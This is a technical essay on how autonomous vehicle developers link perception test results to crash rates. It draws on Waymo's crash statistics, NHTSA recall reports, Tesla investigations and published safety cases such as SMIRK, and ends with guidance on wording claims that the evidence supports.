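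- When did the object become visible to the sensors? If it was already too late to stop, a better detector would not have prevented the collision at that speed.
- Did the planner have a track of the object, with roughly the right position, size and speed, while braking could still help?
- Did the software predict the object's path correctly?
- Did the planner choose a safe plan, and did the vehicle carry it out?

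A developer can check whether a perception error caused a crash by replaying the crash in simulation with the true objects in place of the detected ones. If the vehicle now avoids the collision, the error was a necessary cause. A more cautious planner might also have avoided the collision with the original detections, so some crashes have two causes, and the developer needs a rule for counting these crashes.

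A collision in January 2026 shows why the first question matters. A robotaxi operated by Waymo, which Alphabet owns, struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. According to Waymo's statement, reported in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026), the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact. If the company's account of the timing is accurate, the detector worked, and the remaining question is whether 17 mph was too fast for that street.

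Outsiders rarely get enough data to repeat such an analysis. Since 2021, US operators have had to report crashes to the road safety agency NHTSA under a Standing General Order. Each report contains coded fields and a written narrative. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that nearly all the narratives were partly or completely redacted. The operators also write the narratives themselves. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to determine from the narratives which vehicle struck the other. The recorded contact areas indicated that the automated vehicle was the striking one in 26 crashes, but the model's classification matched in only 7 of them. Jang attributes this to the operators' framing.

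In two fatal US crashes, Teslas were standing still in live lanes with driver assistance engaged, and Tesla has redacted the reasons (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). The public therefore cannot tell whether the cars stopped for an object that did not exist.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo is the only operator with a well-documented crash rate, because it publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

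| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes, against number expected | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 against 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 against 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 against 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages and differences. Waymo plots its own intervals in charts. The intervals in the table are recalculated from the counts, with the human benchmark treated as exact. The real uncertainty is larger because the benchmark involves several choices.

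The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applies it to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives the main results as 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes.

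Teoh and colleagues provide the main independent check. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, and their study is still a preprint. They read the narratives of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged this at least possible for 22%. That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

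Despite this agreement, the benchmarks differ widely in San Francisco, where Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo corrects for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report, which multiplies the human rate by 1 / 0.68, or 1.47. This correction explains almost all of the difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco a factor of 3.6 remains, probably because IIHS used the entire urban area while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts it serves. Waymo's rate is lower than the human one on either benchmark, but a developer who wants to show a reduction of a certain size has to justify which area the benchmark represents.

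The data do not yet show whether Waymo's fatal-crash rate differs from the human one. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for statistical significance and does not report fatal crashes separately. In the IIHS study, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about 1.1 fatal crashes. IIHS found none, a result that had a one-in-three chance even if Waymo were no safer than human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number is about six. Waymo's rate would then be significantly lower at the usual 95% level only if it had been in no more than one fatal crash.

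### Criticisms and replies

The most common criticism is that the benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes this objection in its title, and Teoh and colleagues agree that a crash rate below the human rate does not by itself make a deployment safe. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles unimpaired, attentive drivers cover. Both points are correct, so these data cannot show that a vehicle meets the standard of a competent and careful driver, which European and UN rules use.

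A second objection is that many of the cars are empty. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. In Jang's sample from all operators, the share of crashes with an injury was 28% for driverless vehicles, 44% for those with someone on board and 66% for human-driven vehicles. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Waymo answers that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This is a good reply for the overall crash rate, but it leaves the size of the injury reduction uncertain.

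Waymo's figures also combine many software releases. Waymo says splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group for a statistical comparison. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the crash rate per million miles is falling, so recent versions are probably not worse on average. But a fault that affects one release for a few weeks would barely change the total.

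The figures are also a poor test of false alarms. Waymo counts a crash only if its own vehicle makes contact with something, so it leaves out a collision between two cars behind a Waymo car that braked for a phantom object. Among the crashes IIHS counted, Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers. They were struck from behind 40% less often, but the interval for the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so there may be no reduction. More frequent unneeded braking could explain why this reduction is so much smaller, but so could the little influence a struck driver has over the driver behind.

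### Failures in the regulators' files

Recall reports describe individual failures in more detail than crash statistics do. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). The Robot Report gives the speed as 8 mph and the cause as an error that assigned a "low damage score" to the pole. The map also did not include the road's hard edge. The software apparently detected the pole but treated it as something the car could safely touch, so a detector test might have counted it as a correct detection.

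In *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), Koopman suspects that the car could have driven straight down the alley without trouble. It hit the pole because it was pulling over and the map marked the pole's location as free space. He asks how the low damage score could have passed peer review, simulation and road testing. Waymo corrected the software and the map, and NHTSA (2024) lists all 672 affected vehicles as repaired by 6 June.

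Waymo's recall over gates and chains covered 1,212 vehicles with software older than the release of 7 November 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Waymo filed the report on 12 May 2025. A chain across a driveway is thin and may hang below the height at which a detector is designed to detect obstacles. If a test labels only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, its reported miss rate does not include missed chains.

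The clearest perception failures come from Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. NHTSA opened an inquiry in 2024 into crashes in sun glare, fog and dust, and has since upgraded it to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's findings on nine incidents, one of which killed a pedestrian. The system detected that its cameras' visibility was impaired only immediately before the crash, or did not warn the driver in time. In the crashes that NHTSA describes, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

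This is a common-cause failure, because the same glare hides the car ahead and defeats the software meant to detect glare. Tesla updated that software after the pedestrian's death, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data and labels may have led to under-reporting, so the true count may be higher than nine.

It is unclear whether Tesla's earlier testing had revealed the problem. In July 2026 NHTSA demanded all material related to an internal Tesla document about radar. The agency thinks the document may show that Tesla knew the limits of a camera-only system. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese article from 凤凰网科技 based on reporting by Electrek, describes the demand. Nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's investigation page were redacted or contained redaction requests, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’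 feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

In the main case of 2026, Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones at least 13 times in Phoenix and San Francisco. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) names two causes, failing to recognise the zone and giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Only the first is a perception error, and the defect description joins them with "and/or", so it does not separate their effects. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May, recalled 3,871 vehicles and later returned to freeways.

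The repair did not prevent three Waymo cars from entering a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, noting that the incursions had recurred after corrective action (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Any test of the repair had therefore either left out the situations that came up in November or passed software that could not handle them. Waymo filed two more recalls that month, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. The freeway recall covers 4,488 vehicles and 11 entries into closed lanes, and had no final fix by late November (Hale, 2026, *Waymo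 Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so these incidents would not appear in a crash rate even if the rate included freeways.

In other recalls the failure came after detection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a Waymo car that hit a pickup truck being towed backwards in December 2023, because the software incorrectly predicted the truck's motion. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then set off again while its lights were still flashing. In April 2026 an empty car drove into a flooded section of road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping after detecting a lane that might be impassable. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions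 and changed its maps the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). These changes kept the cars away from the hazard but did not change how they perceive water.

### What a good fleet record supports

Waymo's record supports a strong claim about the whole vehicle. At an assumed average of 25 mph, 271.3 million miles take about 10.9 million hours. Three crashes with serious injuries in that time amount to one per 3.6 million hours, within the target range of one per 10⁶ to 10⁷ hours that Oboril and colleagues set for collisions. With 95% confidence, the rate is no higher than one per 1.4 million hours. The claim applies to surface streets in five metropolitan areas, with the mix of software that drove the miles.

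The crash record does not show that any calculation from perception errors was correct, because mistakes in the calculation's factors can cancel out. In the following invented example, the calculated crash rate equals the fleet's actual rate.

| | Lost objects per million hours | P(danger) | P(collision) | Crashes per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reality | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 1 |

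The vehicle loses a hundred times as many objects as the developer believes, but other drivers nearly always get out of the way. Suppose the fleet then expands to a city with narrower streets, where other drivers have less room to avoid it, and P(collision) rises to 0.05. The real rate becomes ten crashes per million hours. The developer would have thought this impossible, because its calculation gives only two crashes per million hours even if every dangerous situation ends in a collision.

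An upper bound on the crash rate is even harder to test. The ISCaP case study derived a bound of one crash in 126 hours, and any fleet that crashes less often is consistent with it, whether or not the assumptions behind the bound are true.

Early results from a new city are too sparse to show whether automated vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on two crashes in just over half a million miles. The 95% interval runs from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times that rate. By June 2026, after 21 million miles, Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin than its benchmark.

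Insurers deal with the same problem through credibility weighting:

estimated rate = Z × (rate in the new city) + (1 − Z) × (rate elsewhere)

The weight Z rises from 0 towards 1 as local data accumulate, so at first the estimate depends almost entirely on how similar the new conditions are to the old ones. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this kind of weighting to robotaxis, using Waymo's published mileage. Waymo's present cities have hardly any snow, so their crash rates are weak evidence for a snowy city. Past crash rates may also be weak evidence after a camera is replaced or a detector is retrained, even on familiar streets, because the new version can miss objects that the old one found.

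### Indicators that respond sooner

An operator can check the individual factors in the calculation long before there are enough crashes to check the total. UL 4600 calls the measures used for this "safety performance indicators." Each indicator is tied to a claim in the safety case and has a limit. A value beyond the limit means the claim may be false.

The most direct indicator for perception is the rate of missed objects found by reviewing recorded drives. A large offline model labels the recordings, and the operator counts the encounters in which the vehicle was not tracking the object at the last moment it could have braked in time. If the calculation allowed one such failure in 20 million encounters, a random sample of a million encounters should contain one only about 5% of the time. A single confirmed case is therefore a warning that the estimate may be too low, even if nobody was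 hurt. As with test data, the choice of recordings must not depend on what the vehicle detected. The review also has to include human checks or another sensor, because the offline model may miss the same objects as the vehicle.

Late detections are more common, so they give results sooner. For each object, the operator measures the time between the first track and the last moment when braking would have prevented a collision. If this margin shrinks after an update, the detector is finding objects later, even if its recall is unchanged.

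Hard braking is the easiest event to count. The hypothetical limit used earlier allowed one unintended hard braking per thousand hours. At that limit, a fleet of 3,000 vehicles each driving ten hours a day would have 30 a day, so the operator would notice a doubling almost immediately. But a lower count can be misleading, because a car that fails to detect an obstacle does not brake for it. The operator should therefore look at hard braking together with the missed-object rate.

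### Revising the estimate after a surprise

Suppose the calculation predicts 0.5 severe crashes caused by perception per million hours. The fleet drives four million hours, so the developer expects two such crashes, but investigators find six. If the prediction were right, six or more would occur only 1.7% of the time.

A simple Bayesian update treats the prediction as if it were earlier data, worth a crashes in b hours. After k crashes in T hours of driving, the new estimate is

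(a + k) / (b + T)

The assessor has to decide how much earlier data the prediction is worth.

| Weight of the prediction | New estimate per million hours | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 / 4 = 1.5 | 3.0 |
| One crash in 2 million hours | 7 / 6 = 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Ten crashes in 20 million hours | 16 / 24 = 0.67 | 0.96 |

In the last row, the estimate barely rises, although the fleet has had three times as many crashes as predicted. A weight of ten crashes is hard to justify for a calculation that assumes independence or a collision probability, and the gap between predicted and actual crashes is a further reason to reduce that weight.

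The causes of the six crashes matter as much as their number. If two involved ordinary cars and four involved overturned lorries, the ordinary cases match the prediction exactly. The other four belong in the residual term for unlisted hazards, and that term should rise to about one per million hours. Raising every factor in the calculation instead would lead the developer to work on the wrong problem.

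After retraining the detector on overturned lorries, the developer should keep those four crashes in the estimate until the fleet has driven about three million hours without another crash of this kind, or until tests on lorries that were not in the training data show that the detector now finds them. If the retraining had no effect, the fleet would still have a 5% chance of driving three million hours without such a crash.

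## What published safety cases claim, and where the support gives out

An operator can compare its crashes with a prediction only if someone wrote the prediction down. A safety case is the natural place for it, with a limit on harm, the detector's test results and an argument connecting the two. Few published safety cases have all three. Most give either a general claim about the vehicle or precise figures for perception.

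### A complete case for a simulated car

The most open example is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published its code, 185 GB of images and the full safety argument. They limited the system to a country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

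When the radar finds an object that the car would reach within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, part of what the developers call a safety cage, rejects anything that looks unlike the training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. If both accept the object as a pedestrian, the car brakes fully.

The case's top-level requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It specifies no acceptable failure rate, so a single failure would violate it. The lower-level requirements for the camera software are numerical. The table compares four of them with the results on images the developers had not used for training.

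| Measure | Requirement | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians per image, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the version with the safety cage meets all the requirements. However, their results table uses a limit of 3% for five-frame sequences with more than one miss, while the written requirement sets it at 1%. With the written limit, neither version meets all the requirements. The detector alone has too many false detections, and the version with the cage has too many sequences with repeated misses.

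The first row also understates the detection rate, because its denominator includes images without a pedestrian. Within 80 metres, only 152,186 of the 158,066 images show a pedestrian, so a perfect detector would score 96.3%. The version with the cage finds the pedestrian in 98.0% of the images that contain one.

### What the misses have in common

The five-frame results are valuable because few publications report how misses cluster. The detector alone missed 210 of the 152,186 pedestrians within 80 metres, or 0.14%. If frames were independent, the probability of two or more misses in five frames would be about

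10 × 0.00138² = 1.9 × 10⁻⁵

and about 3 of the 152,395 sequences would contain them. Borg and colleagues found 201, about 70 times as many. Part of the cause is probably the edge of the image. Within 50 metres the detector missed 165 pedestrians, and it also missed 165 of the 1,031 whose outline touched the edge of the picture. These are likely to be the same cases. They include people who are just coming into view, a group that matters a great deal to an emergency brake.

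The safety cage reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but it also rejected 2,762 correct detections, all of them within 50 metres. The verification images show only three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The worker accounts for 2,546 of the rejections, or 92%. The developers had trained the software on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the worker's clothes may explain why he was rejected so often.

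Such rejections are more serious because the cage is designed to keep rejecting an object after the first rejection, whatever later frames show. This is reasonable for a cone, but a worker whom the cage rejects at the first check will get no emergency braking. The average miss rate per frame doesn't measure this risk, because one wrong decision determines the outcome of the whole encounter.

There were too few tests of the complete system to find the problem. Borg and colleagues ran 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, chosen so that every pair of test conditions occurred at least once. The car braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at almost its full speed of 16 m/s. They then repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10%, and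 these tests were also successful.

Within 50 metres, the cage rejected 3.2% of correct detections. If it rejected pedestrians at that rate at the first check, there would be about a 20% chance that 50 independent tests all succeeded.

### Where the requirements came from

SMIRK follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine-learning components. AMLAS has six stages: define the scope, set safety requirements for the component, manage the data, train the model, verify it, and test it in the complete system. Each stage ends in an argument, and together the stages require 34 documents or other pieces of evidence. Borg and colleagues produced all 34, but none of these derives a limit on misses from an acceptable number of injuries, and AMLAS does not require that derivation.

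The 93% figure comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked it in a feasibility study and later in the system tests. They adapted other requirements from an earlier York example by Gauerhof and colleagues. According to Salay and colleagues, Gauerhof's group started from the rule that a car must stop at a pedestrian crossing if someone is crossing, and derived requirements for the detector, such as locating pedestrians to within 50 cm. Salay and colleagues find the example compelling but see no general method in it for deriving the detector's requirements from the vehicle's. A 50 cm error might matter greatly for a person at the kerb but hardly at all for one in the middle of the road, so the right limit depends on how the planner uses the position.

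The same gap affects the limits on misses. Even SMIRK's strictest requirement, on five-frame sequences, would allow the software to miss one pedestrian in a hundred throughout the approach, if all approaches were equally long. To estimate how many injuries that would cause, an analyst needs to know how often drivers fail to brake for a pedestrian on such roads. That rate can't be measured on SMIRK's road, which exists only in the simulator and has no real traffic.

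In Germany, carmakers, suppliers and research institutes worked on the same problem in KI Absicherung, a project on the safety of neural networks that detect pedestrians. Related work by Schwalbe and colleagues, summarised by Borg and colleagues, breaks the safety requirement down by such networks' shortcomings and calls for several kinds of evidence. Willers and colleagues, also in that summary, argue that accuracy figures alone cannot establish safety, and that nobody yet knows how to decide when a safety case has covered a concern well enough. A list of neural networks' weaknesses helps a developer choose tests, but it may be incomplete, and good results on every item do not establish a crash rate.

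### A crash rate and an accuracy with nothing between them

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, by Bloomfield and colleagues, contains two sample claims, one of at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence, and the other of 87% accuracy in identifying traffic lights. Salay and colleagues found that the two claims were not connected.

The evidence given for the crash figure is a record of 110 disengagements in 1.4 million miles, not results from perception tests. A disengagement occurs when the automated system hands over control or a safety driver takes it. The 95% upper limit for 110 events over that distance is 92 per million miles, or 89 if the distance was nearer 1.45 million. The sample claim therefore seems to count every disengagement as a crash.

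That is a cautious way of using the data, but the result is of little use as a safety target, because it would allow 45 times as many crashes as the roughly 2 per million miles that a footnote gives for conventional vehicles in the US. The 87% figure for traffic lights is also taken from a test, in which the detector had a recall of at least 0.87, rather than derived from what a vehicle needs at a junction.

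### What companies publish

Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, published a safety case framework in 2021. It divides the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe into narrower claims. According to Salay and colleagues, even the narrowest of these are general. A typical example they give is that the "systems engineering process is appropriate for safety critical design". An assessor could check this with audits and interviews, but no detector result would prove it true or false.

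*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb et al., 2020) describes a process in which the company approves a deployment when its safety methods together support a determination of readiness. The guiding principle is to avoid unreasonable risk. After approval, Waymo monitors whether the vehicles meet the metrics it used to make the decision. This commits the company to act on new evidence, but outsiders cannot recalculate the decision from published figures. A 2023 paper on Waymo's safety case also uses the absence of unreasonable risk as its standard. The company's strongest public evidence is its crash record, which does not depend on any calculation from perception errors.

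The table compares these cases with the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), the calculation for a stopped car. It also includes a pattern by Burton and colleagues, described below in the section on confidence arguments.

| Case | Number for the vehicle | Derivation from perception | Confidence level | Dependence between errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | none | none | none | counts sequences with repeated misses |
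| Bloomfield and colleagues' template | 89 crashes per million miles, as a sample | none | 95% | asks for evidence of independence |
| Aurora, 2021 | none | none | none | not addressed |
| Waymo, 2020 | no published limit | none published | none published | none published |
| Burton and colleagues | left open | required, but not supplied | left open | warns of biases shared by training and test data |
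| ISCaP | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, for one hazard | yes | 99% for the measured inputs | assumes independent frames |

Only ISCaP has an entry in every column, and its treatment of dependence is an assumption.

### Possible reasons for the missing link

A lack of data, the most obvious explanation, fits ISCaP but only partly fits SMIRK. Developers rarely know how strongly errors depend on each other or how often traffic makes an error dangerous. ISCaP had to assume both that frames were independent and how far apart stopped cars were, so better data would have improved its answer. For SMIRK, a simulator supplied a correct label for every frame, which let Borg and colleagues measure how misses cluster. They did not calculate how often the system would fail to brake for a pedestrian, although they could have done so without traffic data because that figure is a probability per encounter.

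A second explanation is that developers choose requirements their detectors can meet. The traffic-light claim, for example, repeats the test result. SMIRK's 93% came from elsewhere, but the developers accepted it after a feasibility study, without an injury analysis to show whether 93% was enough. Developers have a practical reason to do this, because a single-frame requirement derived from a target of one crash in a million hours could be too strict for any detector to meet. Mobileye did start from an overall target, but it reached a feasible requirement for each subsystem only by assuming that the subsystems fail almost independently.

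Companies, including Aurora and Waymo, may have better arguments than they publish, because a full derivation would reveal weaknesses to competitors and lawyers. Liability concerns affected even the work on SMIRK, which will never drive on a road. Borg and colleagues write that industry partners were highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and that legal discussions can completely stall research projects. They removed most of the information about which partner had contributed what. But SMIRK and the template are fully public, so secrecy does not explain the gaps in them.

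Frequent updates explain why a safety case goes out of date, since each retrained detector needs new evidence, but they don't explain why the case never had a derivation. SMIRK's published case covers a single fixed model. A written derivation like ISCaP's would make updates easier, because the developer could see from it which figures to measure again.

The standards offer the best explanation for this gap. UL 4600 requires a safety case and lists many topics for it to address, but leaves the developer to choose the acceptable risk and the evidence. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, asks for an assurance argument for AI components and for safety requirements that trace back to those of the vehicle, but does not prescribe a formula for converting a miss rate into a crash rate. A developer can therefore satisfy an assessor with a careful qualitative argument. SMIRK's developers likewise completed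 every step of AMLAS without calculating how often the car would fail to brake.

There are good reasons for this freedom. A formula that suits a robotaxi with three kinds of sensor may be wrong for a shuttle with one, and a standard that prescribed a formula too early could lock in a mistake such as the independence assumption. But a standard could require every developer to publish and defend a calculation without prescribing which one. Without that requirement, the developers with the weakest evidence have the least reason to publish a calculation.

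### Arguing about the evidence

A safety case can also include confidence arguments, which address how much to trust its evidence. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) describe six points where a safety case for a machine-learning component needs one: the assumptions about the surroundings, the performance required of the component, the training process, the training data, the test data, and the test results.

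The required performance is where the linking argument belongs. The developer must show that a component which meets its requirements is good enough for the safety of the whole vehicle. Burton and colleagues, who work at the supplier Bosch and the University of York, leave this to an analysis of the complete system and concentrate on the tests. They write the claim behind any test roughly as

test score > test target ⇒ P(output is safe | assumptions hold) > required performance

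The inference from test score to road performance needs support. A developer has to show that the score rises and falls with performance on the road, that the test data could reveal the faults that matter, and that the result also holds for conditions nobody has thought of. In their judgement, ordinary test sets are weak on several of these points. They are likely to share the biases of the training data, and an overall score may not reveal a systematic fault.

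In an experiment that illustrates such a fault, Burton and colleagues trained a small network on street scenes and looked for internal channels that respond mainly to the lower half of a pedestrian. They then covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 test images. The ten channels they list were active for 80% to 85% of pedestrians before the covering and for 5% to 25% after it.

This is what one would expect of channels that respond to legs. It does not prove that the detector fails when legs are hidden, and in one of the pictures it still finds a woman whose legs are covered. But a network that relied too heavily on legs would tend to miss people behind parked cars, and would miss the same person in frame after frame. It could still score well on a test set with few such people.

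The requirements in this case study still have placeholders instead of numbers, such as fewer than "FN%" misses per frame. Placeholders are enough to explain the method, but it can't support a crash rate until someone replaces them with numbers. Burton and colleagues observed in 2019 that existing safety standards defined no accepted methods for evaluating machine learning in safety-critical uses, so assessors would inevitably question the strength of the argument and the relevance of the evidence.

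Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby have developed a stricter style of argument called Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and colleagues use in their template. Rushby wants every step inside a safety case to be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the claims below it are. He allows generalising from samples only at the bottom, where test results support a claim directly. ISCaP follows this rule.

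The developer must also list the reasons a claim might be false or inadequately supported, which Bloomfield and Rushby call defeaters, and answer each one. For SMIRK, one defeater might be that the safety cage rejects some kinds of clothing. Answering it would require a test with many more than three human figures.

Assessors still need judgement when they use defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating confidence from such doubts as very much a research topic. In many cases, they expect assessors to work through the defeaters until none seems significant, and then call the confidence adequate. Two assessors may disagree about whether any significant defeaters remain, but they will have a written list to refer to.

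### Whether to state a number at all

People who favour a number for the whole vehicle argue that a developer has to state every factor to calculate it, so a reviewer can recalculate it. For example, anyone can convert the ISCaP bound from frames to hours because its inputs are public. Reviewers have no calculation to repeat when a developer instead claims that its engineering process is appropriate.

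Sceptics reply that such a number looks more precise than it is. The same ISCaP test results give anything from one crash in three minutes to one in 21,000 hours, depending on the analyst's assumptions. A company could publish the favourable figure, and few readers would find the assumption behind it. On this view, good engineering practice, tests of specific scenarios and monitoring on the road should support the claim, because an assessor can inspect all of them.

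This criticism is fair when a single figure is given without its assumptions, but process evidence has a similar weakness. Borg and colleagues had reviewers from several organisations formally inspect their requirements, first reading the document separately and then comparing findings. This is good practice and removes many errors, but even a well-run inspection doesn't establish whether the system misses one pedestrian in a hundred or one in a million.

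The sceptics have a stronger argument in the doubt about the calculation itself. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the argument behind a claimed crash rate is sound. If it is not, the true rate could be anything up to some worst case, so the rate that the assessor should expect is at most

0.95 × claimed rate + 0.05 × worst case

Suppose the claimed rate is 10⁻⁷ an hour and road tests make any rate above 10⁻⁵ implausible. The expected rate is then at most 6 × 10⁻⁷, six times the claimed rate, and more than 80% of it comes from the doubt. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

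| Change | Expected rate per hour, at most |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A better detector lowers the claimed rate to 10⁻⁸ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| More road tests lower the worst case to 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Better evidence raises confidence in the argument to 99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

A detector that causes a tenth as many crashes barely changes the result, while more road tests or a better argument reduce it to a third or less. The exact values mean little because the assessor's 95% is a judgement. The order of priorities is more robust, and an assessor needs numbers to see it.

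The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. A safety case can state both that the crash rate is below a limit and that the developer has taken every reasonable measure to reduce it further. Inspections, audits and scenario tests are good evidence that the developer took care, but only counts of failures and exposure can support the claim that the crash rate is below the limit. A developer without enough of this data can still claim to have taken every reasonable measure, but should say openly that the claim about the crash rate is unproven.

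### Wording a claim that the evidence supports

Published claims often go beyond the results that support them. One row of the template cites a tracker that followed 41% of pedestrians and lost 19%. The sample claim next to it is that the tracking system identifies 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least a second. That figure seems to include the remaining 40%, whom the tracker presumably followed only part of the time. A claim limited to the evidence would give both the 41% and the 19%.

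In simulated clear daylight, with three human figures that were not in the training data, the SMIRK software recognised a pedestrian in 98.0% of images that showed one within 80 metres. It missed the pedestrian at least twice in 2.3% of five-frame sequences. In 25 chosen scenarios, it braked every time and avoided 23 collisions. These results don't establish how often it would fail on a real road, so the claim that "SMIRK is safe" also goes too far.

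For a vehicle that is meant for the road, an overstated claim might read:

> Our perception system detects 99.9% of objects, so the vehicle is ten times safer than a human driver.

A supportable version, with invented figures, would be much longer:

> On the motorways and in the weather listed in the ODD, software version 8.2 fails to track a vehicle ahead in time to brake in fewer than one in a million approaches, with 95% confidence, based on three million approaches without such a failure. At no more than 20 approaches an hour, missed vehicles therefore cause at most one collision in 50,000 hours. Our target is at most one in a million hours, which is 20 times lower. Meeting it depends on the radar detecting vehicles that the camera misses, and we have not yet tested this for unusual vehicles. The claim does not cover false alarms, pedestrians or errors in planning, and it no longer holds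 if we change the detector, the tracker or a sensor.

The longer version is less attractive in a press release because it shows that the tests support only a twentieth of the target. But a regulator who reads it can ask for radar recordings of overturned lorries, or limit the number of vehicles until the developer has them.
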